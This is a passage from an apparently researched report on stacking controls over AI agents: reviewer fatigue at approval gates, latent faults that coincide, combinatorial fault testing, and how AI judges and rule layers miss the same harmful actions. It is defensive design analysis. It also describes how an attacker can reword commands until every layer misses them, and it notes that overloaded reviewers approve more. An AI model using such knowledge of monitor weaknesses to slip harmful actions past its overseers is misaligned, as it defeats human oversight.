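Both designs protect against stale approvals partly by having people review actions again. In Bhadane and colleagues' replay, the share of proposed actions that went to a person rose from 5 in 43 to 14 in 43. A control that raises many false alarms can add far more work. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, ran an experimental checker whose verdicts had no effect. It would have blocked 518 claims that a task was complete, and only two of those blocks would have been correct. If a reviewer had checked every block, they would have read about 259 cases for each real problem.

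Review delays grow faster than the workload. Suppose the database gate's 118 held commands arrive at random over eight hours, about 15 an hour, and the reviewer spends an average of two minutes on each. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from hold to decision is 1/(m − a) hours, where m is the number of commands the reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive. With m at 30 and a at 15, the average is 4 minutes. If a rises to 27, the average settles at 20 minutes, so 80% more traffic makes the delay five times as long. At 29, it reaches an hour. The database can change while a command waits, and a long queue gives the reviewer a strong reason to read less carefully.

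*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewers who also tire. Each reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. If the database reviewer has a capacity of 50 and the bad commands are spread evenly through the day, average reliability over 118 reviews is about 67%. The reviewer therefore catches 12 of the 18 bad commands that the gate and judge hold. The 6 they miss run, as do the 2 that were never held, so 8 of the day's 20 bad commands run, a miss rate of 40%.

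Raising the judge's threshold so that it holds only 16 bad commands and 40 good ones doubles the number of bad commands it misses. But the reviewer then has only 56 commands to read and catches nearly all of the 16 bad ones, so the combined miss rate falls to about 20%.

Turan's own simulation used 125 agent actions. With a reviewer capacity of 50, sending 72% of the actions to the reviewer let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through 39%. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data on people. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than a reviewer would normally see. Extra review can make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but the simulation does not test whether they do.

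The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's trial with planted commands, in which refusals fell over a session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in ordinary work. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects longer queues more than slower reading.

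Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust does, since reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They found that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general drift towards leniency but not an improvement in the agents. The study is therefore consistent with fatigue, but it is much weaker evidence for it than a trial with planted errors, where the right answer is known.

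Even a careful reviewer can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their detection of defects varied widely. Better displays may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that judged its review process by speed or reviewer confidence would have counted that interface as a success.

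Some users stop reviewing commands altogether. Anthropic says people who tire of approving commands in Claude Code can turn to a setting that disables every permission prompt. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups).

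People seem to push back more when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Hyrax, a technology blog, reports from Anthropic's usage data that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but approve almost every individual prompt. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. It still suggests that the company could get more careful review by asking for one decision on a batch of related commands, where it can do so safely.

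*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers a capacity budget. The company tracks the age of the queue, each reviewer's approvals per hour and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the budget, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. It also plants known-bad actions in the approval stream and counts how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. At the database gate, the company could plant five such commands each working day and block them from running even if the reviewer approves them. A month would give about 100 trials, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 70%. Any planted command that never reached the reviewer would reveal a broken connection between the judge, the gate and the queue.

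## How can separate failures coincide without any test having shown it?

Two faults with unrelated causes can be present at the same time and together do damage that neither would do alone. Suppose the company copies its customer database to a backup every night. In March the backup disk fills up, and the backup job stops copying but still reports success. In April an engineer changes a timeout setting and accidentally makes the gate fail open whenever the judge is slow. For weeks neither fault matters, because nobody needs the backup and the judge answers quickly. In May the judge slows down, the gate lets a mistaken deletion through, and the company finds that its latest copy of the records is two months old.

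The full disk and the wrong setting are latent faults, which have no visible effect until something uses the faulty part. They coincided by chance. Failures can also coincide because they share a cause, such as a power cut that stops both the judge and the backup. The arithmetic below would badly underestimate how often that happens.

### How long silent faults overlap

Suppose the gate and the backup each develop one silent fault a year, and each fault lasts 30 days before someone finds and repairs it. Each is then down for 30/365, or 8.2%, of the time. If the faults are independent, both are down for

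(30/365)² ≈ 0.7% of the time,

or about 2.5 days a year. An engineer who checks both on one random day has a 0.7% chance of finding them down together.

The 2.5 days are an average over many years. If the two faults start on random days, they don't overlap in about five years out of six, and in the other years they overlap for 15 days on average. A company could therefore go several years without trouble and wrongly conclude that the arrangement is sound.

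The longest silent failure in Wu's study lasted twice as long as the thirty days assumed here, so the assumption is not extreme. The expected overlap grows with the square of how long each fault lasts. If engineers found each fault within a day, the overlap would fall by a factor of 900, to about 4 minutes a year. They could do this by checking each control often, without having to reproduce the coincidence. Even on that one random day, the engineer has a 16% chance of finding at least one of the two controls down, and repairing either one removes the danger of the combination.

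Aviation regulators call this kind of fault a significant latent failure, which the US rules for large aircraft define as one that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more specific failures or events (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.4*). The same section defines a type of compulsory maintenance task that is set in advance, when the design is certified. A scheduled inspection limits how long a hidden fault can last. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration revised its standards that year to reduce the risk from latent failures in systems such as flight controls.

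Multiplying the two fractions is valid only if each control is equally likely to be down whether or not the other is. But a team that has stopped reading one log has probably stopped reading others. If the gate were twice as likely as usual to be down while the backup is down, the overlap would double to about 5 days a year.

Failures are also more likely to coincide when a system has more controls. Suppose it has 20, each silently down for 30 days a year. Any given pair is down together only 0.7% of the time, but at a random moment there is about a 50% chance that at least two of the 20 are down. Most of those pairs will be harmless. The company needs to know which ones aren't, and it probably hasn't learned that from its tests.

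### Why a single round of tests misses the overlap

Testers typically start with every part healthy, then cause one fault at a time and watch what happens. With 20 possible faults, that takes 20 tests. But the same 20 faults make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all.

Backups make the problem worse because they are designed to make single faults harmless. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies fault injection, the deliberate creation of faults, in software built from many small services that call one another. In its basic example, a request can get its data from a cache or a database. The request still succeeds if testers break only one of them, and fails if they break both. In general, a request with several alternative paths fails when every path contains at least one failed call.

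Suppose three faults on the gate's side would each let a bad deletion of the company's records run, and three on the backup's side would each make the records impossible to restore. If the testers inject these six faults one at a time, the company keeps its records every time, because either the gate stops the deletion or the backup restores the records. But the company would lose its records under nine of the 15 possible pairs of faults, because those nine combine a fault on the gate's side with one on the backup's side.

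Single-fault tests reveal many failures in a system with few fallbacks. When Tan and colleagues injected single faults into a demonstration web shop, 17 of 19 made the page return an error, mostly because the developers had provided no fallback. If the developers added a fallback for each call that failed, the same tests could all pass. The shop would be more reliable, but the remaining ways to break it would be combinations of faults, which single-fault tests never try.

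Even testers who inject the right pair of faults may get the timing wrong. *SequenceFI* (2026), which also concerns systems of small services, observes that earlier work mostly covers which faults to inject and where, but not when they should become active during a request. For example, a gate may correctly handle a judge that is unavailable before the agent sends a command, but mishandle one that fails after flagging the command and before the gate has stored the verdict.

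A laboratory system is also usually new. Its disks have space, its passwords haven't expired and nobody has patched it in a hurry. Many latent faults build up in service, so testers who start from a fresh installation miss them.

### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of faults in its own systems that its tests missed. The faults affected the quality of Claude's answers, not governance controls, but the accounts are useful here because they document how the faults interacted.

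Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that began on 5 August 2025. It sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the process that spreads requests across servers. The change would presumably have done no harm without the routing fault, but with it, the change unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints had spiked on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them to it because it was so ordinary.

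A twentyfold increase of this kind could turn a tolerable fault in a control into a serious one. In the database agent example, 20 of the agent's commands each day should not run. If a similar fault sent commands around the judge, the number of bad commands escaping it would rise from about one a week at 0.8% to about three a day at 16%.

The same account describes another fault that had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software that picks Claude's next word sometimes dropped the most probable one, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in the compiler that translates the code for Google's chips. That bug sometimes produced completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and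 model configurations. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This recovery helps users, but it hides faults much as a backup does.

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared on 23 April 2026. It traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

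| Change | In effect in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April |
| Faulty code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April |

Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, for 12 days, although the headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three as overlapping. The third arrived six days after engineers had fixed the second. Anthropic says that because each change affected different users at different times, the total effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which at first was hard to distinguish from the normal variation in complaints.

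The first change was a deliberate trade of slightly worse results in internal tests for much shorter waits, but users weighed the two differently. The second is the clearest example of a fault that tests missed. The code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn of that session, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

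This code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and a period of everyday use by staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a quick test rarely includes. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

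Neither experiment was a fault, but a harmless change can hide a fault from the people looking for it, and a test run with that change in place gives a misleading pass. For example, an engineer testing new logging software could turn on a setting that makes the database gate wait longer for the judge. The gate would then never time out in the engineers' own tests, so they would never see it fail open.

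The third change, the instruction to keep answers short, had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone might not have been enough.

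### Testing combinations on purpose

Testers can't try a million combinations, but one test can cover many small ones at once. Suppose the company wants to know how its system copes when the judge is down, the reviewer is away or the backup has failed. These four tests include every pair of conditions:

| Test | Judge | Reviewer | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | present | working |
| 2 | working | away | failed |
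| 3 | down | present | failed |
| 4 | down | away | working |

A conventional round would also take four tests, one with everything healthy and one for each fault, but it would never have two faults present together. The four tests in the table above include every pair of faults, but not all three faults at once.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), calls such a table a covering array. The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests include every combination of any three settings. With 34 settings there are about 17 billion combinations, and 33 tests are enough. Testers can ignore 14 of the 34 columns, so the same 33 tests would also include all 1,140 triples of the 20 faults above.

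The number of tests needed to cover every combination of a given size grows logarithmically with the number of settings, but exponentially with the size of the combinations. Covering all groups of four settings instead of all groups of three takes roughly twice as many tests if the settings are on-off, and about ten times as many if each has ten values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that covering all groups of four might take 20,000 tests for 20 inputs with ten values each.

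Covering arrays suit settings better than faults. Every phone has a language and a screen size, and any combination of these should work. In an array of 20 faults, a typical test would include about ten at once. The system would probably stop, and the testers would learn little about which pair was dangerous.

Tan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest combinations of failures that make a request fail, building on a method that Netflix has used at scale. They record the alternative paths that a request can take. If there are two paths, one using services A and B and the other using A and C, the smallest candidates are A alone, or B and C together. The testers make only those candidates fail. Listing the candidates is slow when paths are long. For a request with four paths of 30 calls each, a general-purpose solver could need more than 164,661 seconds (nearly two days). Tan and colleagues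 use their own solver and limit the size of the combinations, adjusting the limit in response to the results. Together, these changes cut total testing time by an average of 76% on four benchmark systems.

This approach is probably the better model for testing a stack of controls, because testers there also need to find which small set of faults defeats every barrier. But the search depends on a correct list of paths. If the nightly script with its own database password is missing from the list, no combination the search tries will include it.

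### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing small combinations of conditions is enough only if failures rarely require large ones. The main evidence comes from a guide by Kuhn and colleagues, which collects studies of six kinds of software. For each failure, researchers worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. For example, a failure that occurs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 requires two conditions.

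| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

Between 32% and 83% of the failures in the first five rows needed at least two conditions, so tests that vary one thing at a time could have missed them. Testing all pairs would still miss between 3% and 47% of the failures in the table. None needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* says that nobody has since found a failure that did. But NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that even testing all six-way combinations can't guarantee finding every defect.

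The figures are less reassuring for governance controls than they look, because they mostly count the inputs and settings that trigger one software bug, not the separate parts that must be broken at the same time. Even if two conditions are usually enough to expose a bug, the number of simultaneous outages needed to defeat a stack of controls depends on how many barriers the designers built.

The studies may also have missed the hardest cases. Only 109 of 342 recall reports for medical devices with software faults contained enough information to count the conditions that caused the failure. A failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce, so its report is more likely to be among the other 233. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, and Kuhn and colleagues call the overall evidence "certainly not conclusive".

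Results were much worse for train-control software. Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, created 1,368 faulty versions of 37 programs from a train manufacturer, each with one small change, such as a different timer or a reversed connection. Testing all pairs caught an average of 52% of the faulty versions per program. Testing all groups of four caught 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and required about 106 tests per program instead of 20.

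This shows that covering every group of four settings is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, at least for software that depends on timing. The finding that most failures need few conditions can still hold, because a test can include the right combination of settings and still use the wrong value within a range, or stop before a timer runs out. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had warned in 2004 that their approach might be less effective for real-time software and for failures that depend on a sequence of events. Many failures in an agent's controls depend on timing or the order of events, including the approval that stays in force after the facts behind it have changed.

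Failures that need many conditions at once may be more common in an AI judge than in ordinary code. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that such failures are rare in ordinary programs because few branches depend on many variables. A neural network has no such branches, and any word in its input can affect how it processes the others. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image and text models under combined disturbances, notes that combination testing assumes most failures need only a few conditions. It adds that earlier uses of the method on neural networks aimed for varied inputs and did not model how disturbances interact. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the gate's ordinary code but largely unproven for the judge.

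Testers also have to know which conditions to combine. The Claude Code bug appeared in sessions that had been idle for an hour, when neither of the two experiments was hiding it. A covering array can easily handle that combination of about three conditions, but testers would have had to list a display experiment among the things that might affect the model's memory.

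## Do stacked controls fail independently?

Two controls can fail together by chance, as when both are out of order in the same week. They can also fail together while working normally, because the same harmful action gets past both. Developers who stack controls usually assume that these shared misses are rare, and they often estimate how rare by multiplying the controls' miss rates.

### The multiplication argument

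Suppose a control misses 10% of harmful actions, and a company adds another that also misses 10%. If the new control misses 10% of the actions that get past the old one, together they miss 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this calculation to ten safety layers. If each layer fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. But if all ten always fail under the same conditions, that probability is still 0.1, so nine of the layers add no protection.

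As with faults that overlap in time, multiplying is valid only if one failure doesn't change the odds of the other:

P(B misses | A missed) = P(B misses).

The argument also requires every control to examine every action and be able to stop it. The judge and reviewer at the database gate don't meet this condition because the reviewer sees only what the judge has held. Their miss rates therefore roughly add instead of multiplying.

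Suppose the company adds a second control that reads every command and can hold it whatever the judge decides. The judge lets 2 of the day's 20 bad commands through. If the second control also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the judge's, one bad command gets past both about every five days.

### Actions that are hard for every control

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written to the same specification should not be expected to fail independently, even when the teams that write them never communicate. Their model applies equally well to controls.

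Let x be a harmful action, and let d(x) be its difficulty, the probability that a control misses it. The control here is one picked at random from all those that developers might have built for the job. Take two such controls with no connection between them. For a particular action x, the probability that both miss is d(x)². To get the joint miss rate in production, average this over the harmful actions that occur there:

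joint miss rate = E[d(X)²] = (E[d(X)])² + Var(d(X)).

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the joint rate predicted by multiplication, and the variance is the error in that prediction. Since a variance can't be negative, the true joint rate is never lower than predicted, and it equals the prediction only if every harmful action is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that controls miss 90% of harmful actions only 1% of the time, and miss the other 10% of actions 60% of the time. Each control then has an overall miss rate of

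0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 6.9% squared, or 0.48%. The true rate is

0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (60%)² = 3.6%,

which is over seven times as high. When the first control misses an action, there is an 87% chance that the action was one of the hard ones, so the second control misses 52% of what the first missed. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of flight-control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. A failure by one version suggests that the conditions were hard, and therefore that another version is likely to fail as well.

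Each additional control of the same kind helps less. Adding a third lowers the joint miss rate only from 3.6% to 2.2%. If the controls failed independently, the rate with three would be 0.03%. Nearly all the remaining misses are on hard actions.

A test set can easily hide this dependence. If the testers include only easy actions, each control misses 1% and the pair misses 0.01%, as expected if they fail independently. The testers could even check for independence and correctly find it in their test set, but the failures would become dependent once hard actions were mixed in.

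Littlewood and Miller later dropped the assumption that both controls come from the same pool. If one method has difficulty a(x) and another has difficulty b(x), then

joint miss rate = E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] + Cov(a(X), b(X)).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example, if the 10% of actions that are hard for each method were easy for the other, each control would still miss 6.9% with the same figures, but together they would miss only 0.13%, well below the 0.48% that independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues admit that such an outcome may be unlikely in practice for separately written programs. The formula still gives developers a reason to aim for a second control whose hard cases differ from the first one's.

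### Twenty-seven programs, then forty-eight

The classic test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before all 27 ran on the same million cases.

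Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level but limited the claim to "the particular problem" they had set, according to their conclusion as quoted on the blog of Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems. They had also asked the students which parts of the task were hardest and found the answers surprisingly similar.

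In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

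Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

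Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. The averages overstate the benefit a little, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Another 18 programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each. If those 18 share a fault, voting fails in any group that includes at least two of them, which is 31% of groups. About 32% of groups failed on at least one input, so a single widespread fault probably explains nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

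That result came from one old specification, with a single program from each combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

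The finding that separate authors, human or AI, tend to get the same things wrong also applies to a stack of controls, but these numbers don't transfer directly. A vote fails when most members are wrong, while a stack in which any control can block an action fails only when all of them miss it.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls of the kind companies use to screen agents' actions miss the same actions. The study tested five controls on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them labelled as actions to block. One control was a set of 174 rules, each of which checks the action for a text pattern. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

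Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 6 actions would have got past both, but 29 did. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and 7 got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 8 or so expected under independence.

To compare such stacks, Yang asks how many truly independent layers would give the same joint miss rate J. If n independent layers each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to J gives

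n = ln J / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the real controls' miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.32.

| Stack | Miss rate of each control | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The second judge therefore added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer, while the rule layer added a whole one. Other pairs followed the same pattern. When escalations to a human were counted as misses, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 independent layers, and the rules plus any one judge to between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65.

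Using a second judge from another company didn't help much. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and ran it on two of the three collections of actions. Paired with the OpenAI judge, it was worth 1.26 layers, no better than two judges from the same company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the vendor by comparing 38 models on how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance by about half as much in the least similar pairs as in the most similar pairs. This measure could help a company choose between two candidate judges, but the overall association between similarity and shared errors was modest, and it comes from exam-style questions.

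#### A lower miss rate can add nothing

Developers usually report a control's miss rate when it works alone, but Yang shows that this figure can be a poor predictor of what the control adds to a stack. A package of extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no action that any stack of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught almost everything the package did. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet it caught a few that stacks of three judges had missed.

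Independence isn't enough either. One of Yang's three collections covered cloud identity, databases, software supply chains and other areas for which nobody had written the default rules. On it the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% on each of the other two. (The collection is outside the rules' coverage, but it comes from the author's own project.)

At the database gate, a second judge like Yang's would miss about half of the bad commands that the first lets through, so one a day would run. Rules that fail independently of the first judge and miss 13% of bad commands would let one through about every four days. Rules that miss 53% would do no better than the second judge, even if they were independent. A company therefore needs a second control that works differently from the first and is also good at catching the bad commands it will actually see.

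If any control can hold a command on its own, adding another can also add false alarms. Two controls that each flag 1% of good commands would together flag almost 2% if their mistakes were independent. That is about 200 of the agent's commands a day, and the reviewer in the example was already tiring at 118.

#### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The judges could also answer "review", which escalates the action to a person. The OpenAI judge gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of the four, if those escalations count as catches, but an unremarkable 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with this choice, and in each case counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most. For instance, adding that judge to the other three seemed to catch 21 more actions, but 8 of those were escalations.

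The right count depends on how many escalated actions the reviewer stops, and Yang's experiment didn't include a reviewer. If reviewers stopped only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused planted commands, the judge's effective miss rate would be 8.7%. Tests should therefore measure reviewers' performance, or at least report both counts.

#### How far the result goes

The finding that judges share many of their misses is fairly secure. It held when Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed model versions, and it agrees with the studies of AI-written programs. The evidence for the apparent independence of rules and judges is much weaker. Seven joint misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules and judges failed Yang's formal test of whether they were close enough to independent, so Yang claims only to have detected no coupling.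 Within each of the three collections, the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of pair overlap.

The actions also favoured the rules. Yang wrote the software that contains the rules, and all three collections of actions come from that project. The developers tuned the rules on one collection, and when actions in another exposed a gap, they added a rule and kept the action in the set. Every control missed most of the 558 risky shell scripts from another research team. On those scripts, the rules-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though still further from overlap than the pairs of judges.

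Nobody in the study was trying to get past the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then reword it until the judge accepts it. Because such an attacker looks for actions that every layer misses, a joint miss rate measured on ordinary test actions doesn't show how well the layers would stop one. Yang cites one earlier study with such an attacker, by Alotaibi and colleagues, which tested seven layers of defence against jailbreaks. Misses were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of layers that the study could measure.

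Yang could not establish why the judges miss the same actions. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how the study measured it, and the remainder does not prove that the judges share a flaw. The cause affects which control a company should add next. If the judges share a flaw from their training, a model with different training might help, but if the commands are hard to judge from their text, the company probably needs a control that uses other evidence, such as the number of rows a deletion would affect.

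### Common causes

Controls can fail together because the same cases are difficult for all of them, even if nothing connects the controls. They can also fail together from a common cause, which is a single fault or dependency that disables several at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that engineers had triplicated for safety.

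Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that take its partners down too. If two controls each fail with probability p, the joint probability is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p and β both at 10%, the joint probability of failure is 1.8%, not far above the 1% that independence predicts. If the developers improve both controls until p is 1% and β stays the same, the joint probability falls to 0.11%, which is eleven times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Common causes therefore matter most when the individual controls are good, which is also when multiplying their failure probabilities gives the lowest estimates.

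Two AI controls can share many causes of failure. Both may read the same shortened copy of a long command, or call the same provider's servers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adds shared training data, base models, vendor training methods and prompts. He notes that an established standard for software verification defines independence by organisation: a separate team, management and budget. Two companies can meet that definition and still license the same model. He therefore wants developers to measure independence for each pair of controls, by dividing the observed joint miss rate by the rate expected if the two failed independently, which is the product of their individual miss rates. That ratio is about 4.7 for Yang's two judges and about 0.9 for the rules and the judge.

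Ghanem extends the idea to the agent and its checker. A model that tends to write a certain flaw may also tend to miss it, so the checker could miss a larger share of the agent's real mistakes than of those testers plant. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it across building, defending and attacking software together. A company could test it with little effort at the database gate by comparing the judge's miss rates on the agent's own bad commands and on bad commands that people wrote.

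A human reviewer may not be independent of the judge. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the judge's verdict before forming a view is more likely to repeat its errors. A faulty instruction also affects every control. If the company's deletion policy leaves out the duty to keep records for seven years, the rules, both judges and the reviewer can apply the policy correctly and still approve the same unlawful deletion.

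Multiplying the miss rates of stacked controls assumes that the controls fail independently. In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify this assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low. For example, testers can show that a control misses fewer than one harmful action in 1,000 by running about 3,000 with no misses. If two such controls were independent, together they would miss fewer than one in a million. Checking that rate directly would take about three million harmful actions, and testers who could run that many would not need to assume independence.

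### Do test stages miss the same faults?

The same mathematics applies to a sequence of tests. Suppose each of two stages finds 80% of the faults in a control. If the stages are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the faults survive both. If the second stage only repeats the first, 20% survive, because the second stage finds no new faults.

Littlewood and colleagues worked this out for faults rather than harmful actions, defining a fault's difficulty as the probability that a test method fails to find it. Applying the same method twice, even with fresh test cases, never does better than it would if the two applications failed independently, and almost always does worse. For example, if four fifths of the faults are ordinary and the rest are awkward, a method that finds 95% of the ordinary faults and 20% of the awkward ones finds 80% overall and leaves 20%. A second application reduces the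 remainder to 13% of the original faults, and a third reduces it to 10%.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the benefit of changing methods with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers put eight faults into each of two programs. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the second program, the students who read the code missed 44% of the faults on average, and those who ran tests missed 49%. Multiplying these averages gives 21.7% as the share of faults that one reader and one tester together would miss. Using the miss rate for each fault instead, Littlewood and colleagues calculated 17.9%. By the same method, two readers would miss 25.3% and two testers 32.9%.

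The pair missed fewer faults than independence predicts because the methods had trouble with different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. In the first program, the methods had a slight tendency to miss the same faults, and the pair would miss 19.9% of them, slightly more than the 19.4% that independence predicts but still fewer than using either method twice. With eight faults per program and students doing the work, the difference between the two programs could easily be chance. The per-fault calculation also assumes that a reader and a tester working on the same program would not influence each other.

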